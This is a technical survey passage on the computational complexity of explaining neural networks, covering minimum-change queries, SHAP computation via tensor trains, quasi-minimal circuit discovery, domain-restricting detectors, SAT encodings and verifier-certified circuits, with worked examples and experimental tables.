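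Even where the separation holds, the shallow networks are not easy to explain. A reduction from *dominating set* shows this for one hidden layer. The problem asks whether a graph has k vertices such that every other vertex is adjacent to at least one of them. *Confronting Intractability via Parameters* (2011) presents it as equivalent, under parameterized reductions, to a satisfiability problem that is complete for W[2]. The network has one feature per vertex, and for each vertex v a neuron

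max(0, 1 − the sum of the features of v and its neighbours).

The rest of the construction is the same as in the reduction from vertex cover, so flipping at most k features of the all-zero input changes the output exactly when the graph has a dominating set of size at most k. The reduction keeps k the same, so minimum change required is W[2]-hard with respect to k even with one hidden layer and weights of −1 and 0.

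An FPT algorithm is therefore unlikely at any depth above zero. The obvious method is to try every set of k features. Each run takes less time on a shallower network, but the number of sets is the same. A 28-by-28 black-and-white image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, whether the network has 5 hidden layers or 35.

The method does not extend to sufficient reasons. Every problem in the majority hierarchy has an XP algorithm, which tries all assignments with k ones. The smallest sufficient reason query has no XP algorithm unless P = NP, because with k = 0 the query is to decide whether the network gives the same output on every input, which is coNP-complete even with one hidden layer. The method also does not apply to counting completions, because that query has no parameter k.

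Relaxing the definition of a sufficient reason doesn't make depth matter either. A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to determine the output with a given probability. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work showing that finding such reasons is NPᴾᴾ-hard for formulas made of clauses, where NPᴾᴾ is NP with a subroutine that can compare counts. One hidden layer can represent every such formula, so the problem is also NPᴾᴾ-hard for networks with one hidden layer.

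### SHAP values

Depth also gives no relief for SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a widely used method that assigns each feature a share of the output. It does so by comparing the expected output before and after the feature's value becomes known. For a network M, an input x and a set S of known features, let V(S) be the expected output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others come from a probability distribution. With n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

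φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering.

For the small network "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃", the input (1, 1, 1) and fair coin flips, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| x₁ only, or x₂ only | 3/4 |
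| x₃ only | 1 |
| Any two or all three | 1 |

For x₁, the term for S = ∅ is 1/3 · 1/8 and the term for S = {x₂} is 1/6 · 1/4. The other two terms are 0, so φ₁ = 1/12. By symmetry φ₂ is also 1/12, and φ₃ is 5/24. The three values add up to 3/8, which is the actual output (1) minus the expected output with nothing known (5/8).

This equality holds for every model, so subtracting the sum of all SHAP values under the uniform distribution from the output gives V(∅), the proportion of inputs with output 1. In the example, 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, so 5 of the 8 inputs have output 1. Computing exact SHAP values is therefore at least as hard as counting the inputs with output 1.

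Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study the effect of depth and width on this problem. They consider *binarized* networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all −1 or 1. Each neuron checks whether at least R of its inputs have the value that its weights favour. They prove that:

- computing SHAP values is #P-hard with one hidden layer
- it takes polynomial time for each fixed width, so it is in XP with width as the parameter
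- it is fixed-parameter tractable when width and the largest R are both parameters

The hardness proof encodes each clause of a 3SAT formula as a hidden neuron with R = 1. The output neuron is positive exactly when all clauses are true, so counting the inputs with a positive output is the same as counting the formula's satisfying assignments.

The proof has two limits. First, each clause neuron takes only three features as input, but a binarized network by definition has a weight of −1 or 1 on every connection. For correlated features, we can fix this by writing each variable as two features that are always equal, so that weights of 1 and −1 cancel out any variable a clause does not contain. Second, the theorem also covers empirical distributions, which consist of a list of data points. For these, V(∅) is an average over the list, so the link to counting doesn't establish hardness and this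 case needs a different proof.

### Reading the features with counters

The algorithm for narrow networks reads the features one at a time and keeps a counter for each neuron in the first hidden layer. A counter can stop at R, because the neuron outputs 1 from then on. After the last feature, the counters give the on/off pattern of the first hidden layer, and a lookup table stores the network's final output for every pattern.

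The small network fits this scheme if h₁ turns on when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and h₂ turns on when x₃ is 1. On the input (1, 1, 0), the counters start at (0, 0), move to (1, 0) after x₁ and to (2, 0) after x₂, and stay there after x₃. Then h₁ is on and h₂ is off, so the table gives output 1. The counters have only six possible states.

Marzouk and colleagues write this procedure as a *tensor train*, a chain with one table of matrices per feature. Each feature's value selects a matrix from its table, and the product of the selected matrices gives the output. To compute SHAP values, they combine this chain with one for the distribution and one for the factors in the SHAP formula. For each feature, the combined chain covers both the case where its value comes from x and the case where it comes from the distribution. It also records the size of S, since the factor depends only on that number.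 Multiplying the matrices therefore sums over all the exponentially many sets S without listing them. Neighbouring matrices can be multiplied in parallel, so enough processors could finish the computation in time polynomial in log n.

With W₁ neurons in the first hidden layer, there are at most (R + 1)^W₁ counter states. For W₁ = 5 and R = 3, this bound is 1,024 regardless of the number of features. If R can be as large as the number of features, five neurons reading 784 features can need about 3 × 10¹⁴ states, which is why bounding width alone gives only an XP algorithm. Even with R = 3, the bound for 50 neurons is about 10³⁰, so the method suits only very narrow networks.

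### Whether the width bound is vacuous

If the width and R are at most 10 and everything else can grow, the numbers of inputs and sets S have no fixed limit, so searching through them would not take polynomial time. The bound is therefore not vacuous, unlike Adolfi and colleagues' width bound for sufficient reasons, which also covers the input layer. The counters avoid the search by grouping inputs that have the same effect on the first hidden layer.

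Depth can also grow. The algorithm fills its lookup table by running the later layers on all 2^W₁ patterns of the first hidden layer, and it requires only that those layers run in polynomial time. They can even be wide, since only the first hidden layer has to be narrow. Marzouk and colleagues conclude that width, rather than depth, is the main obstacle for SHAP. More precisely, the obstacle is the number of separate sums that the network computes directly from its features.

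The same idea solves the minimum change required problem for the networks in Barceló and colleagues' depth theorem. Because their weights are short, each neuron in the first hidden layer has polynomially many possible sums. An algorithm can store the smallest number of flips that produces each combination of sums, then run the remaining layers on each one. This takes polynomial time at any depth if the width of the first hidden layer is fixed.

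Short weights are essential here. Two ReLU neurons can test whether a weighted sum s of the features equals a target T, because max(0, s − T) + max(0, T − s) is 0 only when s = T. With long weights, deciding whether some choice of features reaches the target is the *subset sum* problem, which is NP-complete.

| Restriction on the network | Minimum change required | Counting completions, and SHAP with independent features |
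|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, short weights | NP-complete, W[2]-hard with respect to k | #P-hard |
| First hidden layer of fixed width, short weights | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| One hidden layer of two neurons, long weights | NP-complete | #P-hard |

The polynomial-time entries also depend on Boolean features. With a single real-valued input, as Bournez and colleagues proved, verification is NP-complete at width four.

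## Choosing a query that matches what practitioners ask

Someone who has to explain a trained network usually can't make it narrower or shallower, but they can ask a different question about it. For circuits, it helps to require a weaker property of the circuit or to consider fewer neurons or inputs. Accepting a slightly larger circuit with the original property does not help. Finding a smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out, under standard assumptions, efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size or within any chosen percentage of it.

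### One known breaking point

In a minimal sufficient circuit, every neuron is a breaking point, meaning that deleting it changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues define a *quasi-minimal* circuit as a sufficient circuit that comes with one breaking point. Its other neurons may be superfluous.

To find a quasi-minimal circuit, an algorithm fixes an order in which to delete the neurons. The full network gives the right output by definition. If deleting all these neurons changes the output, then some deletion along the order must turn it from right to wrong. The neurons left just before that deletion form a quasi-minimal circuit, and the deleted neuron is its breaking point. Binary search finds such a deletion by testing the middle of the order and continuing in the half that starts with a right output and ends with a wrong one.

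As an example, take a network with one hidden layer of eight neurons, h₁ to h₈. On the given input they add 2, 1, −4, 1, 3, 1, −1 and 2 to the final sum, and the output neuron has bias −3. The sum is 2, so the output is 1. Deleting the neurons in the order h₁, h₂, …, h₈ gives:

| Neurons deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final sum | 2 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
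| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search tests four deletions (output 1), then six (output 0), then five (output 0), without computing the whole table. It returns the circuit h₅, h₆, h₇, h₈ with h₅ as the breaking point. It misses the earlier change at h₂, but this is harmless because any change from 1 to 0 is enough.

The method requires the fully ablated network to give a different output. Adolfi and colleagues assume this in their proof because no neurons are left at that point. But if the output neuron is deleted too, the search may return it as the breaking point, which is uninformative. If the output neuron has to stay, the condition can fail. The small network for "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃" outputs 0 on (0, 0, 0), and it still outputs 0 without its two hidden neurons because the output neuron's bias is −1. Running the ablated network once is enough to check the condition.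 If it fails, the remaining biases already produce the decision, and a smallest sufficient circuit contains no hidden neurons.

### What the faster search loses

Conmy and colleagues' 2023 method for automated circuit discovery tests a network's components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal has little effect on behaviour. This takes n forward passes for a network with n components. Adolfi and colleagues point out that binary search would reduce the number to about log₂ n and still guarantee a quasi-minimal circuit. For a network with 30,720 hidden neurons, that is 15 passes instead of 30,720.

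The circuits are usually different. On the eight-neuron example, the one-at-a-time method tests the neurons in order from h₁ to h₈ and keeps h₂, h₆ and h₈. This takes eight tests, while binary search kept four neurons after three tests. A second pass deletes h₂, which became unnecessary once h₇ was deleted, and leaves h₆ and h₈, neither of which can be deleted. But h₅ alone is also sufficient, since 3 − 3 = 0, so the smallest circuit has one neuron.

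Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) rank these kinds of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. A circuit is *locally minimal* if deleting any single component breaks it, and *subset-minimal* if deleting any group of components breaks it. A circuit can be locally minimal without being subset-minimal. In one of their examples, three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Deleting any one component changes the function, but deleting both copies of x₁ leaves x₂, which is what the three computed together. For a network with n components, they count about log₂ n checks to find a quasi-minimal circuit, n for a single pass, and up to the order of n² to find a locally minimal circuit.

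The single pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit if the property is *monotone*, which means that adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. The property is not monotone in the eight-neuron network, because h₃ contributes −4 and adding it to the circuit that contains only h₅ changes the output.

The order of deletion also matters. If the search deletes the neurons with the smallest contributions first, it reaches h₅ alone in three tests. With one hidden layer, one output neuron and a given input, this order always leads to a smallest circuit, for the same reason that ranking features works for perceptrons. In deeper networks, a neuron's contribution depends on which others remain, so the order is only a heuristic. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients to choose the order.

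They leave the global version of the query open. In that version, each test would have to compare the circuit with the network on every input, so even log₂ n tests could take a long time.

The same search works for *patching*, where the analyst replaces the values of some neurons with their values on another input y. The goal is to find a set of neurons whose replacement gives the output for y on every input in a list, together with one neuron that has to be in the set. The two ends of the search are easy to guarantee, because replacing every neuron produces the output for y, and replacing none fails if at least one listed input has a different output from y.

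### Neurons chosen in advance

An analyst who already suspects certain neurons can use the circuit robustness query. This query is coNP-complete in general but fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H, the chosen set of neurons. Even when H is large, the search can be short if k, the largest number of deletions to test, is small. If H has 100 neurons and k is three, there are 166,750 sets to test.

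Adolfi and colleagues write that this also holds for the global version, but their proof needs the number of inputs as a second parameter, and their table lists the version without it as open. A variation on the 3SAT reduction shows that the second parameter is necessary unless P = NP. Let g be a hidden neuron whose value is always 1, and let the final sum be g − 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, each of which is 0 if its clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network then outputs 1 exactly on the satisfying assignments, but if g is deleted, the sum is at most −1 and the output is always 0. Deleting g therefore changes the output on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the global query is coNP-hard even when H contains a single neuron.

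Another easy query is to find the neurons that respond to a concept. Given a list of inputs that show the concept and a list of inputs that don't, the task is to find neurons whose value is at least t on every input in the first list and below t on every input in the second. An algorithm only has to run the network on both lists and compare the values with t. Adolfi and colleagues think the tractability of this problem is probably connected to researchers' long search for such "grandmother neurons".

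| Query | Number of runs | What the analyst gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal circuit for one input | About log₂ n | Knowing whether the other neurons are necessary |
| Quasi-minimal patching for listed inputs | About log₂ n per listed input | The same, and any claim about unlisted inputs |
| Robustness of a chosen set H on one input | At most 2^\|H\| | Any claim about neurons outside H |
| Neurons that respond to a concept | One per listed input | Evidence that the neurons affect the output |

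For listed inputs, the analyst can easily close the last gap by deleting a neuron that passes the test and running the network again.

### Which inputs count

A sufficient reason must guarantee the network's output for every setting of the features it leaves free, including settings that never occur. If the inputs are 28-by-28 black-and-white images, nearly all of these settings look like noise. A set of pixels may fail as an explanation only because some meaningless pattern in the other pixels would change the output.

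In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study queries that ignore inputs outside the distribution of interest. They add a detector, a second classifier that outputs 1 on inputs from that distribution and 0 on all others. With the detector, a set of features is a sufficient reason if every completion that the detector accepts leaves the output unchanged. The other explanation queries likewise search or count only accepted inputs.

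Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data for the network "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃", and take the input (1, 1, 1), which has output 1. The value x₁ = 1 is now a sufficient reason for that output, because x₂ must also be 1. It would not be sufficient if x₁ and x₂ could differ. The minimum change that flips the output rises from two features to three, because (0, 0, 0) is the only input with x₁ = x₂ and output 0.

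Adding a detector can make an easy query hard. Amir and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that classifies small images as "0" or "1". Finding a minimal sufficient reason for the tree takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-hard when a neural network is used as the detector to determine which images count as digits. They also prove that, in general, if the detector is hard to explain, so is the model inside the detector's domain.

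A tree with a single test is enough to see why. Suppose the tree outputs the value of a feature y, and the detector is a network that checks a 3SAT formula with y added to every clause as an extra literal. If y = 1, every clause is true and the detector accepts. If y = 0, it accepts exactly the assignments that satisfy the original formula. Given an input with y = 1, the query is whether the tree gives a different answer on some accepted input. Such an input exists exactly when the original formula is satisfiable, so the difficulty comes entirely from the detector.

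Two easy models can also be hard in combination. Suppose one perceptron defines the domain by accepting inputs with 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ ≥ 8, and another classifies those inputs by whether the same sum is at least 9. Starting from (1, 1, 1), changing the output without leaving the domain requires a sum of exactly 8, which only (1, 1, 0) gives. With many features and long weights, this is the subset sum problem again, although minimum change required is in P for each perceptron separately.

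This helps to explain another result by Amir and colleagues. They ask when one model can both classify inputs and recognize the relevant ones, if separate models of the same type can do each. Neural networks and decision trees can, but linear classifiers cannot unless P = NP. For MLPs, then, adding a neural detector doesn't move the queries into a higher complexity class, but it can make the instance much larger, because recognizing realistic images is often harder than classifying them. The detector's mistakes also carry over into the explanation.

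A simpler way to restrict the domain is to list the inputs that count, such as all the images in a test set. For MLPs, this lowers the complexity of the smallest sufficient reason query from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to NP-complete, since an algorithm can check a proposed reason by going through the list. For perceptrons, it raises the complexity to NP-complete. For each listed input with a different output, the reason must include at least one feature on which that input differs from the given one. Finding a small set of features that does this is the *hitting set* problem, which is NP-complete and arises even for a perceptron that computes the "and" of all its features.

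### Removing inputs altogether

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives a measured example of how much the domain matters. This single-author preprint is about deleting inputs of a system, such as sensors or form fields, without changing any of its decisions. It does not bear directly on circuits, because the deleted parts are inputs instead of neurons. The remaining inputs also differ from a sufficient reason, because they must determine the decision in every case, while a sufficient reason concerns only one decision.

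The example is a digit classifier that reads sixteen image blocks with four possible values each. On 510 distinct held-out inputs, eleven blocks are enough to determine all its predictions. If the classifier has to accept all 4¹⁶ combinations (about 4.3 billion), it needs fifteen. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in blocks outside the original eleven and receive different predictions. Deleting the four blocks would therefore pass every test on the held-out inputs but change the prediction for some admissible input. The block counts don't measure how often such inputs occur in use.

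The full check was feasible because the classifier is structured as a decision tree. Each leaf covers a box of input values, so the check can compare pairs of boxes instead of searching through 4.3 billion inputs. For a model given as a general Boolean circuit, Simas proves that checking the deletion of one input is coNP-complete, even with only two possible decisions.

Restricting the domain also affects whether the smallest set of inputs to keep is unique. If every combination of values is possible, there is exactly one such set, made up of the inputs that can change a decision by themselves. If some combinations are missing, there can be several. For example, when only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur and require different decisions, either input can be dropped, but not both. For circuits with a restricted domain, choosing a set within a given size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, according to Simas. The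 paper's computer-checked proofs cover some finite statements but not its complexity results.

### What a solver can do

An analyst who does need a smallest circuit can use a SAT solver if the query is in NP. The local versions of the sufficient circuit and patching queries are NP-complete, and so is the local ablation query, which asks for a small set of neurons whose deletion changes the output. All three can therefore be translated into SAT. The formula has one variable per neuron for whether the neuron stays in the circuit, and further variables for the bits of each weighted sum. The solver either finds a circuit within a given size limit or proves that none exists. A binary search over the size limit finds the smallest circuit in about log₂ n calls.

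Adolfi and colleagues recommend the translation but report no experiments with it. The size of the formula alone could be a problem, because it has to represent every non-zero weight, and a fully connected network with twelve layers of 3,072 neurons has about 104 million weights.

A single SAT call is probably not enough to find a global sufficient circuit, but two solvers can alternate. The first proposes a circuit that agrees with the network on a short list of inputs, and the second searches for an input on which they differ. If the second solver finds one, it is added to the list and the first solver tries again. If the second solver proves that no such input exists, the circuit is globally sufficient. This process can take exponentially many rounds.

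### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues combine a relaxed form of minimality with a verifier. They look for circuits that match the network throughout regions around data points, a requirement stronger than agreement on one input but weaker than agreement on all inputs. The single-pass method avoids searching through sets of neurons. It needs only one verification query per component, which checks whether the circuit still matches the network everywhere in the region without that component.

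A verifier normally examines one network, so the full network and the circuit are combined side by side into a single network that feeds the same input to both. The verifier then has to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ. This is an ordinary reachability query on a network up to twice the size of the full one.

They ran the method on image classifiers for four datasets. The network architectures and region sizes come from earlier verification studies, in particular the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The verifier was α,β-CROWN, which they describe as the current state of the art. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters (groups of neurons that share weights) for the other three datasets. A baseline ran the same single pass but checked each deletion only on sampled inputs. They computed one circuit for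 each of 100 batches per dataset.

| Dataset | Mean time, sampling | Mean time, verifier | Mean circuit size, sampling | Mean circuit size, verifier | Sampled circuits that hold on the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
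| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

All circuits found with the verifier hold on the whole region, because the algorithm deletes a component only after the verifier has proved the deletion safe. The last column shows that on every dataset more than half of the sampled circuits failed, and on TaxiNet about nine in ten did. Using the verifier instead added at most about three components on average, but took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as much computation.

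A second experiment varied the values that replace the deleted components. Analysts commonly use zero or the component's average, both somewhat arbitrary choices. Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to work for every combination of values that the deleted components can take on an input in a region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test. The certified circuits were about the same size and took between 3 and 90 minutes each on average.

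They also prove that the property becomes monotone if the circuit must withstand changes to both the input and the replaced values at once, provided two conditions hold. The region for the replaced values must contain the region for the inputs, and any mixture of values from different inputs must be reachable. Ordinary networks can easily violate the second condition. If two neurons always have the same value, a mixture that takes each neuron's value from a different input can give them different values, which no single input produces.

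When the property is monotone, a particular circuit can be proved to be the smallest. A *blocking set* is a set of components from which every sufficient circuit must contain at least one. On the input (1, 1, 1), the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ of the small network from the first section form a blocking set, because deleting both changes the output but deleting either one alone does not. Given any collection of blocking sets, the size of the smallest hitting set, meaning the smallest set with at least one component from each, is a lower bound on circuit size. Hadad and colleagues collected blocking sets of up to three components and computed this bound with a solver. Some circuits from the single pass had exactly this size, which proves that they were as small as possible, even though finding a smallest circuit is intractable in the worst case.

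All these circuits have well under a hundred components. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models, and they expect their method to scale only as fast as verification does.

### Trained networks and the worst case

The networks in hardness proofs encode cliques or logical formulas and do not come from training. A practitioner can therefore object that the theorems are about networks they will never encounter. Strictly speaking, the objection is right, because even if a problem is NP-hard, an efficient algorithm could still be correct on every network anyone has trained.

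Adolfi and colleagues partly anticipate this. They show, again under standard assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm can answer the hard circuit queries correctly on all but a small number of instances. This is stronger than ordinary NP-hardness, but the mistakes are still counted over all possible instances. Trained networks are a tiny part of these, so an algorithm could fail on a great many instances and still work on every trained network. They suggest looking for structure in learned weights that separates easy cases from hard ones, but leave this as a possible direction for future work.

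Adolfi and colleagues also use their theorems to explain problems that researchers have observed. Existing circuit discovery methods often find different circuits, and some find circuits that match the network on the tested inputs but fail on others. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a polynomial-time method is unlikely to find minimal or globally correct circuits, so it finds something closer to quasi-minimal local ones. The high failure rate of sampled circuits in the 2026 experiments is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Those circuits failed because the baseline checked only samples, and they would have failed even if globally correct circuits were easy to find.

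Redundancy might make circuits easier to find in trained networks, because a heuristic is more likely to find one when many produce the same behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues reply that this makes the result harder to interpret, because each of these circuits is a competing explanation. Suppose a behaviour needs ten neurons and the network contains two interchangeable copies of each. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest circuits, and two analysts could both be correct while reporting circuits with no neuron in common. No test of sufficiency can single out one of these circuits as *the* mechanism. With the robustness query, an analyst can at least learn that the circuit is one of several, because the output survives the deletion of any one of the twenty neurons but not of both copies of the same neuron.

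How much the worst case matters also depends on what someone claims. The theorems conflict with a claim that a tool can find the smallest circuit in any network in reasonable time, but not with a claim about one circuit in one network, which can be supported by evidence about that circuit. A single run shows that the circuit is sufficient on one input, a verifier can show that it is sufficient on a region, and a matching lower bound can show that it is the smallest. Average success on past networks is weaker evidence, especially if the people who built the network want to hide something from the auditor, because they can follow the reductions to build a hard formula into it.
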